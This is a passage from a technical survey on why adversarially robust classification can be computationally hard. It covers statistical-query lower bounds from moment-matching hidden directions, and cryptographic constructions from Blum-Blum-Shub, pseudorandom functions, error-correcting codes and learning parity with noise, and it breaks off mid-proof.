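Under a Gaussian, every hᵢ with i ≥ 1 has average 0. If A matches the first m Gaussian moments, then a₁, …, aₘ are therefore all 0, and the series starts at degree m + 1. Now take two directions v and v′ with inner product t. For a Gaussian x, the numbers v·x and v′·x are Gaussians with correlation t, and a standard identity states that the average of hᵢ(v·x) · hⱼ(v′·x) is tⁱ if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two series then leaves

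χ(P_v, P_v′) = Σ aᵢ²tⁱ, summed over i > m,

which is at most

|t|^(m+1) · Σ aᵢ² = |t|^(m+1) · χ²(A, G).

This is the correlation lemma of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Each matched moment removes one term from the start of the sum, where the terms are largest because t is small.

In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If A matches three moments, the correlation is at most 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ times χ²(A, G). If A matched no moments, the correlation could be a million times larger.

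The effect also shows up in a direct calculation. Suppose the values along v are ±1, so that their fourth moment is 1, not the Gaussian 3. A learner who looks along a different direction w, with w·v = t, sees the fourth moment

t⁴ · 1 + 6t²(1 − t²) + 3(1 − t²)² = 3 − 2t⁴.

For t = 0.01 that is 2.99999998. The learner would need an extremely precise estimate to detect the difference from a Gaussian, and the same holds for nearly all directions it might try. Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this from the fourth moment to the entire distribution of the data along w. They show that its chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian is at most t^(2(m+1)) · χ²(A, G), which is 10⁻¹⁶ · χ²(A, G) in this example. A learner that projected the data onto random directions would therefore need an exponential number of attempts to see anything unusual.

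### Counting the queries

The rest of the argument resembles the one for parity. The oracle answers each query q with the average of q under the plain Gaussian whenever the tolerance τ allows it. This answer rules out only the secret directions for which the true average of q differs from its Gaussian average by more than τ.

Suppose q has a true average more than τ above the Gaussian one for s different directions, with densities P₁, …, Pₛ. The difference for each Pᵢ is the Gaussian average of q · (Pᵢ/G − 1). Adding up all s differences and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with q between 0 and 1, gives

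sτ < √(Σ χ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)) ≤ √(sβ + s²κ),

where the sum runs over all i and j, β bounds the correlation of a density with itself, and κ bounds the correlation of two different ones. Squaring and solving for s gives

s < β/(τ² − κ), provided that τ² > κ.

The same bound holds for directions whose average is too low, so one query rules out at most 2β/(τ² − κ) candidates. Ruling out N candidates therefore takes on the order of N(τ² − κ)/(2β) queries.

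N can be enormous. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an inner product above t in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2), so there is a set of about e^(t²d/4) directions in which every pair has an inner product of at most t in absolute value. In a million dimensions with t = 0.02, that is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ directions. If A matches nine moments and χ²(A, G) is 1, then κ is about 10⁻¹⁷. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which already takes about 10¹⁶ samples per query, one query rules out at most 2 × 10¹⁶ candidates, so the learner would need on the order of 10²⁷ queries.

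Until then, for nearly every secret direction, the learner has received the same answers about both classes, all matching a plain Gaussian. The classifier f that it outputs is itself a possible query, so for nearly every secret direction, the probability that f outputs 1 is within τ of its Gaussian value in both classes. This means f outputs 1 almost equally often for both, and its accuracy on balanced classes is within τ of 1/2. The lower bound therefore rules out learning even a classifier that is only slightly better than guessing.

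The bound limits the learner's running time but not the number of samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their learning problems have simple SQ algorithms that, when simulated with data, need close to the minimum number of samples. However, those algorithms make exponentially many queries.

### Several directions at once

The Hermite calculation is specific to k = 1, so Bubeck and colleagues needed a different, less precise argument for more directions. They first replace the list of nearly perpendicular directions with a list of k-dimensional subspaces. If k is at most a small power of d, there are 2^(d^Θ(1)) subspaces such that a unit vector in any one of them has a projection of length at most d^(−0.49) onto each of the others.

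Take two of these subspaces, U with directions u₁, …, uₖ and V with directions v₁, …, vₖ. Let a(s) be the ratio of A to the bell curve at s, minus 1. Because A matches m moments, the Gaussian average of sˡ · a(s) is 0 for every l from 0 to m. The correlation between the two versions of class 0 is the Gaussian average of

(1 + a(u₁·x)) ⋯ (1 + a(uₖ·x)) · (1 + a(v₁·x)) ⋯ (1 + a(vₖ·x)),

minus 1. Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms. Each is the average of a product of a(uᵢ·x) over some set S of indices and a(vᵢ·x) over some set T. If either set is empty, the average is 0 because the remaining factors are independent and each has average 0.

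Now suppose that neither set is empty and that S is at least as large as T. Each vᵢ has a small component inside U, of length at most d^(−0.49), and a large one perpendicular to U. Bubeck and colleagues expand a(vᵢ·x) as a Taylor series in the small component, up to degree m. The result is a polynomial in uⱼ·x, with coefficients that depend only on the perpendicular components.

If every expansion has degree at most m, the polynomial's total degree is at most m times the size of T, and so at most m times the size of S. So at least one direction uⱼ in S appears with degree l ≤ m. Since uⱼ·x is independent of everything else in the product, the average contains the factor E[sˡ · a(s)], which is 0.

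Only terms in which at least one expansion goes past degree m survive. These contain at least m + 1 factors of size d^(−0.49). The smoothing noise keeps the derivatives of a(s) under control, with the l-th derivative at most m^(O(l+1)), and the correlation of two different subspaces comes out as at most

m^(O(k)) · d^(−Ω(m)).

The correlation of a distribution with itself is at most m^(O(k)). If |𝒰| is the number of subspaces, the learner needs on the order of

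|𝒰| · (τ² − m^(O(k)) · d^(−Ω(m))) / m^(O(k))

queries. The same calculation covers class 1, with B in place of A.

### A limit on how robust the classifier can be

The factor m^(O(k)) is the cost of using many directions. Each additional direction multiplies the bound on how far the data deviate from a Gaussian by some power of m, while moment matching suppresses the shared part of this deviation by a factor d^(−Ω(m)). The suppression wins only if m^k is well below d^m, and this means that k must stay well below

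m · log d / log m.

The robustness of the vote is of order √(k/m), so with this argument it can't exceed the order of √(log d / log m). When m = d^γ, this limit is √(1/γ), a constant independent of the dimension. This is why √(1/γ) appears in the theorem.

With a smaller m, Bubeck and colleagues can increase the budget to log^(1/2−η) d for any small η > 0. The lower bound then applies to statistical queries with an accuracy of about 2^(−2^(log^Ω(η) d)) instead of 2^(−d^Ω(γ)). This bound is weaker, but the accuracy is still smaller than 1 over any polynomial in d, so no polynomial number of samples can provide it.

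The budget stays small in absolute terms. The conference version of the paper states it as log^0.49 d, for data of length about √d. In a million dimensions, the budget is about 3.6, ignoring constants, while a typical input has length 1,000. The theorem therefore covers changes of a fraction of a percent of an input's length. This is enough for adversarial examples in the usual sense of changes too small to notice, but it leaves open whether robustness to much larger changes could also be hard to achieve.

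Bubeck and colleagues consider any task that has a perfectly robust classifier at budget Ψ(d). They ask how fast Ψ must grow before some polynomial-time algorithm is sure to find a classifier with robust error of at most 1/3 at budget 1. A year later, the conference version of their paper, which added Yin Tat Lee as an author, reported a cryptographic construction with a budget proportional to √d, the largest order possible for data of that length.

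### Later lower bounds for hidden directions

One of Diakonikolas and colleagues' main results concerns mixtures of k Gaussians. They used a smoothed k-point quadrature along a single secret direction, which produces k thin parallel layers that they call "parallel pancakes". The layers barely overlap, and order k · log d samples are enough to determine the mixture, but every SQ algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) time to learn it. The "robust estimation" in their title refers to corrupted training data, not to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed at test time. Bubeck and colleagues added a second planted distribution, so that there are two classes to tell apart, and used many secret directions instead of one.

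Later papers removed technical conditions and extended the bounds to other kinds of algorithms. The original method required χ²(A, G) to be finite, which is one reason for smoothing the points. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, proved nearly optimal SQ bounds from matching moments alone, including for hidden subspaces. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) extended the method to labelled data, where the label depends on the input only through a hidden subspace. If the labelled distribution matches m moments in the appropriate sense, SQ algorithms need complexity d^(Ω(m)).

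Other papers prove bounds against algorithms that do not fit the SQ model:

- Low-degree tests compute a polynomial of limited degree in all the samples together. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) used hidden directions to prove bounds against them for several estimation problems with corrupted data.
- Sum-of-squares algorithms search systematically for proofs that consist of polynomial inequalities, and they are among the most powerful general methods known. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) considers plain Gaussian data with no hidden direction. If A matches m moments and meets some mild conditions, then with fewer than about d^((m+1)/2) samples these algorithms cannot prove that no hidden direction exists, even at a degree that grows slowly with d.
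- Polynomial threshold tests compare a polynomial of the data with a cut-off. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) gave the first bound against them for this problem.

For m = 3 and d = 10,000, the sum-of-squares bound is roughly 10⁸ samples. The SQ argument gives the same number, since a correlation of 10⁻⁸ requires a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ and thus about 10⁸ samples per query. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement makes it more plausible that the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the SQ model. However, these results mostly concern one hidden direction and do not automatically extend to the many directions that Bubeck and colleagues need for a large budget.

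Several papers from 2026 construct new distributions with matching moments, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* is the closest to robustness. In smoothed learning, the learner only has to compete with classifiers that still do well after small random noise is added to the input. The paper constructs a distribution that matches k Gaussian moments but has large, regularly spaced gaps at a scale of 1/√k, the same scale as the gaps between the two quadratures. Noise much smaller than 1/√k does not fill these gaps, so the task remains hard for SQ algorithms. This kind of hardness therefore does not depend on worst-case changes to the input, since it also occurs with random noise, which is weaker than an adversary.

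Matching moments can also disguise missing data. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026), an adversary hides some samples from a Gaussian whose mean has shifted slightly, so that the visible ones match many moments of an unshifted Gaussian. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) cuts off the part of a Gaussian beyond a threshold t ≥ 6 and restores the Gaussian's first ⌊t²/32⌋ moments without raising the density anywhere by more than a factor of 1 + 2e^(−5t²/32).

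None of these bounds covers every efficient algorithm. For instance, nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, is not an SQ algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues expect it to need exponentially many samples on their task, because an input's distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution. They believe the task is hard for all efficient algorithms but could not prove this. However, lattice methods solve some hidden-direction problems that have little or no noise. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) describes a related problem in which many moments match exactly and simple algorithms still succeed, although it adds that non-Gaussian component analysis itself is believed to be hard.

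## Tasks built from pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions

In a second paper from 2018, Bubeck and colleagues rule out all efficient learners under a cryptographic assumption. They use a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a much longer one. No efficient algorithm can tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Class 0 consists of random strings and class 1 consists of the generator's outputs, so an efficient learner that could classify them would break the generator.

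With an ordinary generator, nobody could classify the strings quickly. The task therefore needs a trapdoor generator G, which comes with secret information t that allows some efficient algorithm A to recognise the outputs:

P[A(t, G(s)) = 1] − P[A(t, y) = 1] > 0.99,

where s is a random seed and y is a random string. Anyone who holds t can classify the strings, but the learner never sees t.

### Squares modulo a product of two primes

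Bubeck and colleagues take their generator from Blum, Blum and Shub (1986), in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator*. It uses a number N = pq, where p and q are large primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It starts with a number x₀ that is a square modulo N, squares it repeatedly,

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² mod N,

and outputs a 0 for every even xᵢ and a 1 for every odd one. In an example that Blum and colleagues give, N = 7 · 19 = 133 and x₀ = 4. The sequence is 4, 16, 123, 100, 25, 93, after which it returns to 4, and the output is 0 0 1 0 1 1.

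Each step forwards takes one multiplication, but a step backwards requires a square root. The four square roots of 4 modulo 133 are 2, 40, 93 and 131. Only 93 is itself a square modulo 133, so it precedes 4 in the sequence. For every N of this form, exactly one of the four roots is a square, so each number in the sequence has a unique predecessor.

This root is easy to find if you know the factors of N. Raising x to the power (p + 1)/4 gives the root modulo p, and raising it to the power (q + 1)/4 gives the root modulo q. For x = 4, these are 4² ≡ 2 modulo 7 and 4⁵ ≡ 17 modulo 19. The only number below 133 with these two remainders is 93. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the root without the factors.

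Bubeck and colleagues run the generator backwards. A seed of n bits encodes x₀, and x₁, x₂ and so on are successive square roots. An example of class 1 is the seed followed by the parities of these roots, and an example of class 0 is a random string of the same length. A classifier that has the factors of N, which are the trapdoor, can read x₀ from the seed, compute the roots and compare their parities with the rest of the string. With 2,048-bit seeds and 20,000-bit strings, a random string matches all 17,952 parities with probability 2⁻¹⁷⁹⁵².

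On the order of n examples are enough to determine this classifier, because the log|F| bound grows with the number of bits in the key. As before, putting a label coordinate in front of the string makes ordinary learning easy.

### From a classifier to quadratic residuosity

The quadratic residuosity assumption concerns recognising squares modulo N, also called quadratic residues. The Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute without knowing the factors of N, divides the numbers that share no factor with N in half. No number with symbol −1 is a square, while exactly half of those with symbol +1 are. The assumption states that for nearly all N, no efficient algorithm can tell whether a number with symbol +1 is a square noticeably better than by guessing. Squares are easy to recognise given the factors of N, so the assumption implies that factoring is hard.

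Suppose an efficient learner could produce a classifier f with 60% accuracy on this task without the label coordinate. Anyone could then train f without knowing the factors. To make an example of class 1, they would pick a random square, square it repeatedly, and write down the last number, which serves as x₀, followed by the parities in reverse order.

The next step turns f into a method for guessing parities. Consider strings whose seed and first j parities are genuine and whose remaining bits are random. With j = 0 these are random strings, and with j = m, the total number of parities, they are outputs of the generator. An accuracy of 60% means that f answers 1 more often on outputs than on random strings, by 0.2. As j rises from 0 to m, at least one single step must therefore raise the frequency of this answer by 0.2/m or more. To guess the parity at that step, put a random bit in its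 place, fill the later places with random bits too, and run f. If f answers 1, keep the bit, and otherwise reverse it. The guess is right with probability at least

½ + 0.2/m.

It requires only the number xⱼ₋₁, because squaring that number repeatedly gives all the earlier ones and their parities.

If a number x has Jacobi symbol +1, then exactly one of x and N − x is a square, because p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Both numbers have the same square, y = x² mod N. The generator uses x as the root of y if x is a square, and N − x if not. Since N is odd, one of these two numbers is odd and the other is even, so a guess about the root's parity is also a guess about whether x is a square. In the small example, 40 and 93 both have the square 4. If the root that the generator uses is odd, then 93 is the square and 40 is not.

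With 17,952 parities, the advantage over a coin flip is only about 0.00001, but repetition can increase it. Multiplying x by the square of a random number does not affect whether x is a square, and multiplying it by −1 reverses the answer. A majority vote over tens of billions of such randomised versions would reliably determine whether x is a square. The number of versions is large but polynomial in n, so an efficient learner would refute the assumption. Blum and colleagues had already proved that their generator is unpredictable backwards under this assumption, and Bubeck and colleagues conclude that every efficient learner performs close to chance on some task in the family.

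### Counting the nearby strings

A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are so rare. With 2,048-bit seeds there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ of them among the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings. Consider the rule that answers 1 if the string lies within 2,000 flips of any output, and let the adversary flip up to 2,000 bits. The rule is always right about class 1. It can fail on a random string only if that string was within 4,000 flips of an output to begin with. The number of strings within a fraction β ≤ 1/2 of the bits of a given string of length M is at most 2^(H(β)M), where

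H(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β).

For β = 0.2 and M = 20,000, this is about 2¹⁴⁴³⁹. At most 2¹⁶⁴⁸⁷ strings are that close to at least one output, so the rule fails on a random string with probability at most 2⁻³⁵¹³.

Bubeck and colleagues call a classifier maximally robust if its budget is a constant fraction of the largest Euclidean distance between any two inputs. Flipping k bits moves a string by a distance of √k. For strings of 20,000 bits, 2,000 flips are therefore a distance of about 45, and the maximum is about 141. In general, a Euclidean budget of order √M on strings of length M allows a constant fraction of the bits to be flipped, whereas √M flips would be a distance of only M^(1/4). The budget is easy to mistake for a number of flips because Degwekar and colleagues also write it as order √n, in a paper that otherwise counts flipped bits.

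### A gap in the efficient classifier

The counting argument shows that a very robust classifier exists, but checking all the outputs would take far too long. Bubeck and colleagues claimed that the factors of N also make such a classifier efficient. Degwekar and colleagues found that this does not follow, because the factors help only when x₀ is intact. If an adversary flips one bit of x₀, the classifier reads a different number, whose square roots are unrelated to the parities in the string.

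The obvious remedy is to use the factors to test every string within c flips of the input. This takes on the order of Mᶜ tests, which is polynomial only if c is constant. The search can skip the parities and cover only the seed, because a classifier with the right seed can accept any string that agrees with most of the parities it computes. For a 2,048-bit seed, that still means testing about 1.4 billion candidates for exactly three flips and about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for ten. Overwriting the whole seed with zeros takes only about 1,024 flips, well within the 2,000 that the inefficient rule tolerates.

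In Euclidean terms, Bubeck and colleagues claimed an efficient classifier with a budget of order √M, while the argument supports only a constant. For larger budgets, their task might belong to World 4 or to World 2, where no efficient robust classifier exists. Degwekar and colleagues listed three open questions in 2019:

- whether the factors allow efficient classification after more than a constant number of flips;
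- whether they allow it when random noise flips each bit with probability 1/√n;
- whether they are of any use when x₀ is missing and the parities are otherwise untouched.

They describe the last as a long-standing question in computational number theory.

In the 2019 conference version, which merges their two papers, Bubeck and colleagues still list the existence of an efficient, maximally robust classifier among the task's properties. In a remark at the end of that section, they acknowledge that it is unclear whether such a classifier exists, since an adversary can corrupt the seed, and they refer to the repair by Degwekar and colleagues. The abstract's claim that robust learning is easy for a learner with unlimited computing time and hard for an efficient one does hold for the original task.

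### A pseudorandom function inside an error-correcting code

The repair uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer codeword so that a decoder can recover the message even after some bits have changed. The simplest code repeats every bit three times and decodes by majority vote, so it corrects one flip in each group of three. Degwekar and colleagues use a much better code, by Guruswami and Indyk, that encodes n bits as m = O(n/γ³) bits and corrects up to (1/4 − γ)m flips, for any constant γ > 0. Encoding and decoding both take polynomial time. With γ = 1/8, the code corrects up to m/8 flips wherever they occur.

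Encoding each string of the Blum-Blum-Shub task in this way is enough to fix it, because the decoder restores the seed before the classifier uses the factors. Degwekar and colleagues also give a new task that requires only one-way functions. In place of a generator it uses a pseudorandom function, a family of functions Fₖ with a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute Fₖ(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm A that may request values at inputs of its choice can tell Fₖ from a function U whose values are independent coin flips:

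|P[A with access to Fₖ outputs 1] − P[A with access to U outputs 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such functions from any one-way function.

Let Fₖ take n − 1 bits to a single bit, and let C be the code. For a random key k and a uniformly random x, the two classes are

D₀: (0, C(x, Fₖ(x))),

D₁: (1, C(x, 1 − Fₖ(x))).

The first bit is the class label. The rest encodes x together with either Fₖ(x) or the opposite bit. Without the code, no robust classifier would exist, because flipping the last bit of (x, Fₖ(x)) would produce a valid example of the other class.

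Degwekar and colleagues prove three properties of this task. The first is that ordinary learning is easy, because the classifier that outputs the first bit makes no errors.

The second is that an efficient robust classifier exists. It has the key k built in, ignores the first bit and decodes the rest to a pair (x, c). It outputs 0 if c = Fₖ(x) and 1 otherwise. If the adversary flips at most m/8 bits, the decoder recovers the original pair exactly, so the classifier is correct on every input.

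The third property is that no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. The adversary P sets the first bit to 0, which takes at most one flip. Suppose a learner's classifier f were right about the changed inputs with probability ½ + α. This would give a way to test whether an unknown function g is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Make training examples by choosing random x and a random class b, requesting g(x), and encoding x with g(x) for class 0 or with 1 − g(x) for class 1. Put b in front.
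2. Run the learner on these examples to get f.
3. Make one more example with a new random input x* and a random class b*, set its first bit to 0, and check whether f answers b*.

If g is Fₖ, this is exactly the situation the learner faces, and f is right with probability ½ + α. If g is truly random and x* did not occur in training, then g(x*) is a coin flip that the learner knows nothing about. The encoded bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either class, so f is right with probability exactly ½. With T training examples, x* repeats an earlier input with probability at most T/2ⁿ⁻¹. So the test distinguishes the two cases with an advantage of at least

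α − T/2ⁿ,

and because Fₖ is pseudorandom, this must be negligible. T is polynomial, so T/2ⁿ is negligible, and α must be negligible too.

With a 1,000-bit code, the classifier that holds the key tolerates any 125 bit flips, but an adversary can reduce every efficient learner to guessing by flipping a single bit. If the adversary can also change coordinates by fractions, the classifier can first round each one to 0 or 1. The adversary then needs a Euclidean change of at least √(126/4), or about 5.6, to make 126 coordinates round incorrectly, so the classifier is robust to any smaller change. With a 100-bit key, a learner with unlimited time needs only about 7,000 examples per class to achieve a robust error of at most 1%.

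Degwekar and colleagues also suggest, without working out the details, that a decoder that returns a short list of possible messages could raise the tolerance to nearly half the bits, but this is impossible under their own definition of a robust classifier. Codewords from opposite classes differ on average in at most about half their bits, since otherwise some bit would be more common in one class than in the other and a learner could use it to tell the classes apart. An adversary can therefore often take an example from each class and reach the same string from either one by flipping about a quarter of its bits. Any label for that string is wrong for one of the two examples. The limit for this kind of task is therefore about a quarter of the bits, which the codes by Guruswami and Indyk already approach.

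Once the first bit is gone, a learner cannot classify even undamaged codewords, because doing so means predicting a pseudorandom function. The difficulty in this task therefore does not come from the adversary. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an efficient algorithm cannot even learn to produce new examples of the two classes.

### Starting from any class that is hard to learn

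*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) turns any class of functions that is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense into a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly, so the construction doesn't need a specific cryptographic function.

Let c be an unknown function from that class, defined on strings of n bits, and let k ≥ 1 be the number of bits the adversary may flip. The new task repeats each bit of x 2k + 1 times and appends the label c(x). For k = 1, the string 10 with label 1 becomes

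111 000 1.

The true class of a new string is c applied to the majority bit of each block, ignoring the last bit of the string. Changing a block's majority takes k + 1 flips, so no change within the budget alters the true class, and the proof covers both versions of robust error. Ordinary learning is again trivial because the last bit gives the class.

An efficient robust learner for this task would also give an efficient ordinary learner for the original class, which has none. Given labelled examples (x, c(x)), one repeats the bits of each x, appends its label and runs the robust learner to get a classifier h. To classify a new x, one repeats its bits, appends a random bit in place of the unknown label, and applies h. This input differs from a genuine example in at most the last bit, so h classifies it correctly except with a small probability, bounded by its robust error.

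If the original class is finite, the required number of examples again grows with the logarithm of its size. That number does not depend on k, since a learner with unlimited time can undo the repetition and learn c directly.

The repetition code keeps the proof short but makes the strings long. With n = 100 and k = 5, the strings have 1,101 bits and tolerate five flips. However large k is, the adversary can flip only about one in every 2n bits. Gourdeau and colleagues note that BCH codes, a classical family of error-correcting codes, shorten the strings to about n + k log n bits. The codes that Degwekar and colleagues use would tolerate flips in a constant fraction of the bits here too.

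The assumption that some class is hard to learn is slightly weaker than the existence of one-way functions. One-way functions imply it, but Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the converse probably fails. Their conclusion is also weaker than in the pseudorandom-function task, where every efficient learner does no better than chance for a random key. A class counts as hard to learn if every efficient learner fails to reach low error for some function and distribution, which may differ between learners. The failing learner might still do much better than chance. Gourdeau and colleagues' argument also extends to learners that can request the label of any string, as long as the original class is hard for such learners.

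### The origin in public-key cryptography

Researchers used cryptography to construct hard learning problems long before they studied adversarial examples. Degwekar and colleagues credit the task of telling (x, Fₖ(x)) from (x, 1 − Fₖ(x)) to Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). Kearns and Valiant in turn credit Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali with the underlying result that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all functions that small Boolean circuits compute.

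Kearns and Valiant wanted to find simpler functions that are still hard to learn. They explain the link between cryptography and learning with an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can invert, because she holds a trapdoor. Bob sends her a message x as f(x). Eve can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, which gives her pairs (f(x), x) that are labelled examples of the inverse function. If she could learn the inverse from these examples, she could read Bob's messages. Yet the inverse is not complicated, since Alice computes it quickly with her trapdoor. In the Blum-Blum-Shub task, the robust classifier corresponds to Alice's decryption method and the learner corresponds to Eve.

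With this approach, Kearns and Valiant prove that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits would break the RSA cryptosystem, recognise quadratic residues and factor Blum integers. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its classifier takes. The form matters because some hardness results disappear when the learner may choose a different one. For example, learning an OR of two ANDs is NP-hard if the learner has to output a formula of the same type, but can be done in polynomial time if it may output another type.

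Threshold circuits are simplified neural networks in which each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. A majority vote is a threshold unit, so applying the construction by Gourdeau and colleagues to threshold circuits that are hard to learn adds only one layer of votes at the input. The resulting robust classifier is still a small threshold circuit of constant depth, but under the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant, no efficient algorithm can learn to classify as robustly as it does.

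## Tasks built from noisy codes and lattices

In the pseudorandom tasks, a learner that loses the label coordinate cannot classify even clean inputs. Degwekar and colleagues also built a task with no label coordinate, in which all the difficulty comes from the adversary's changes. An efficient learner can classify clean inputs perfectly and generate new ones, but it does no better than guessing after a few random bit flips. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard.

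### Learning parity with noise

LPN is the parity problem with noisy labels. A secret string s of length n marks the subset of positions, and each example is still a linear equation in the bits of s, but its label is wrong with probability η, the noise rate.

Gaussian elimination, which solves the noise-free version, works by adding equations together, and a sum of k equations is wrong whenever an odd number of them are. This happens with probability

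(1 − (1 − 2η)ᵏ)/2.

For η = 0.1, a sum of 20 equations is wrong 49.4% of the time, so it gives almost no information about s. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) notes that researchers widely conjecture that LPN is hard even for quantum computers.

LPN is also a problem about error-correcting codes. If the m example strings are the columns of a matrix A, the correct labels form the row sA, with all arithmetic modulo 2. The strings sA for all possible s form a linear code, meaning that the sum of two codewords is also a codeword. Solving LPN means decoding a noisy codeword sA + e of a random linear code, where e has a 1 at each wrong label. The decision version only requires distinguishing (A, sA + e) from (A, r), where r is a random string. The two versions are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

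The noise rate determines how hard the problem is. A simple attack picks n equations at random and solves for s, which works if none of the equations is wrong. This happens with probability about e^(−ηn), so the attack takes polynomial time when η is of order log n/n and about e^(√n) attempts when η is 1/√n. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known algorithms still need time 2^(O(ηn)) in most settings. Degwekar and colleagues work with noise rates of order 1/√n, where the best algorithms are still far from polynomial time, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026).

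### Telling codewords from flipped codewords

The task uses a code of length m = 8n, defined by a matrix H with 2n rows. A string y is a codeword if Hy = 0. Each row of H is a check, a set of positions in which every codeword has an even number of ones. Class 0 consists of random codewords, and class 1 of random codewords with every bit flipped.

A single check on an odd number of positions is enough to classify clean inputs. For instance, a check on three positions holds for 110 and fails for the flipped string 001.

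A learner can find such a classifier by Gaussian elimination. The code has about 2^(6n) codewords, each a sum of some of 6n basic codewords. Except with probability less than one in a million, 6n + 20 random examples of class 0 contain a full set of basic codewords. The learner can then test whether a new string is a sum of some of its examples. If it is, the string belongs to class 0, and otherwise to class 1.

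Adding up a random selection of the same examples gives the learner a new, uniformly random codeword, and flipping all its bits gives a new member of class 1. The learner has found both a generator and an evaluator, terms that Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in 1994. A generator is a circuit that turns random bits into samples from (almost) the right distribution. An evaluator computes the probability of any given string, which here is 2^(−6n) for a codeword and 0 for any other string.

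So the learner knows both distributions completely, and a shortage of data cannot explain a failure to be robust.

The clean task is easy in the sense that Gaussian elimination solves it. For a random code of this size, the average of a bounded query over the codewords typically differs from its average over all strings by at most about 2^(−3n), and the same holds for the flipped codewords. Statistical queries therefore cannot separate the two classes even without an adversary, and a network trained by gradient descent would probably fail on the clean task. By contrast, logistic regression was enough for clean inputs in the hidden-direction task of Bubeck and colleagues.

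### Planting sparse checks

A classifier that relies on a typical check is fragile. The check covers about half of the 8n positions, and flipping any one of them reverses its result. A check on few positions is much harder to disturb, because most flips miss it. Degwekar and colleagues therefore plant n sparse checks in H and keep them secret. Their sampling procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a random matrix A with n rows and 8n columns, and a random n × n matrix S.
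2. Choose a matrix E with n rows and 8n columns, where each row has exactly t ones in random positions. The number t is odd and about √n/3.
3. Let H consist of the rows of A followed by the rows of SA + E.

Every codeword y satisfies Ay = 0 and (SA + E)y = 0, so Ey = 0 as well. The rows of E are therefore valid checks for the code, although none of them appears in H.

Each row of SA + E is a codeword of the code that A generates, plus t errors, so it is an LPN sample with noise rate t/8n. If LPN is hard at that rate, we can replace these rows with random ones, one at a time, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from the original. H is therefore computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random matrix, and E is a trapdoor for it.

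The robust classifier has E built in. Given an input ỹ, it computes

z = Eỹ mod 2

and counts the ones in z, which are the failed checks. Suppose the adversary flipped the positions marked by a string ε, so that ỹ = y + ε for class 0. Then z = Eε, because Ey = 0. Each flip affects only the checks that contain the flipped position. With overwhelming probability no position lies in more than t of them, so a budget of √n flips causes at most

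t · √n ≤ n/3

failures. For class 1, every check fails on the undamaged input because t is odd, and the adversary can repair at most n/3 of them. At least 2n/3 failures remain.

The classifier should therefore output 0 if at most n/2 checks fail, and 1 otherwise. Degwekar and colleagues give the threshold as n in both the preprint and the conference version. This appears to be a slip, since z has only n entries, so the printed rule would always output 0. In their proof, class 1 has at least 2n − n/3 failed checks, as if E had 2n rows. The theorem holds as stated with a threshold of n/2.

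For n = 3,600, the inputs have 28,800 bits, each row of E has 19 ones, and the budget is 60 flips. An input of class 0 fails at most 19 · 60 = 1,140 checks, which is below the threshold of 1,800, and an input of class 1 fails at least 3,600 − 1,140 = 2,460, which is above it. These bounds are loose, because a position lies in only 2.4 checks on average. For a typical E, an adversary would need at least about 240 flips to reach the threshold.

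These parameters illustrate the arithmetic but are too small to be secure. A learner can work out all valid checks from its samples and pick about a quarter of the positions. Gaussian elimination then gives, for each picked position, the check that contains it and no other picked position. Most of these checks cover about 10,800 positions. Any row of E with exactly one of its 19 positions among the picked ones also appears in the list, and is easy to spot because it covers so few positions. One attempt should reveal roughly a hundred of the 3,600 rows. For this attack to need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, n would have to be about 1.3 million and the inputs about ten million bits long.

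### Why efficient learners fail

The adversary in the hardness proof flips t random positions, which is well within its budget. Its choice of positions does not depend on the input, the classifier or the code.

Suppose an efficient learner produced classifiers that labeled such noisy inputs correctly 60% of the time. The proof changes the experiment in two steps and shows that neither step can noticeably lower the success rate.

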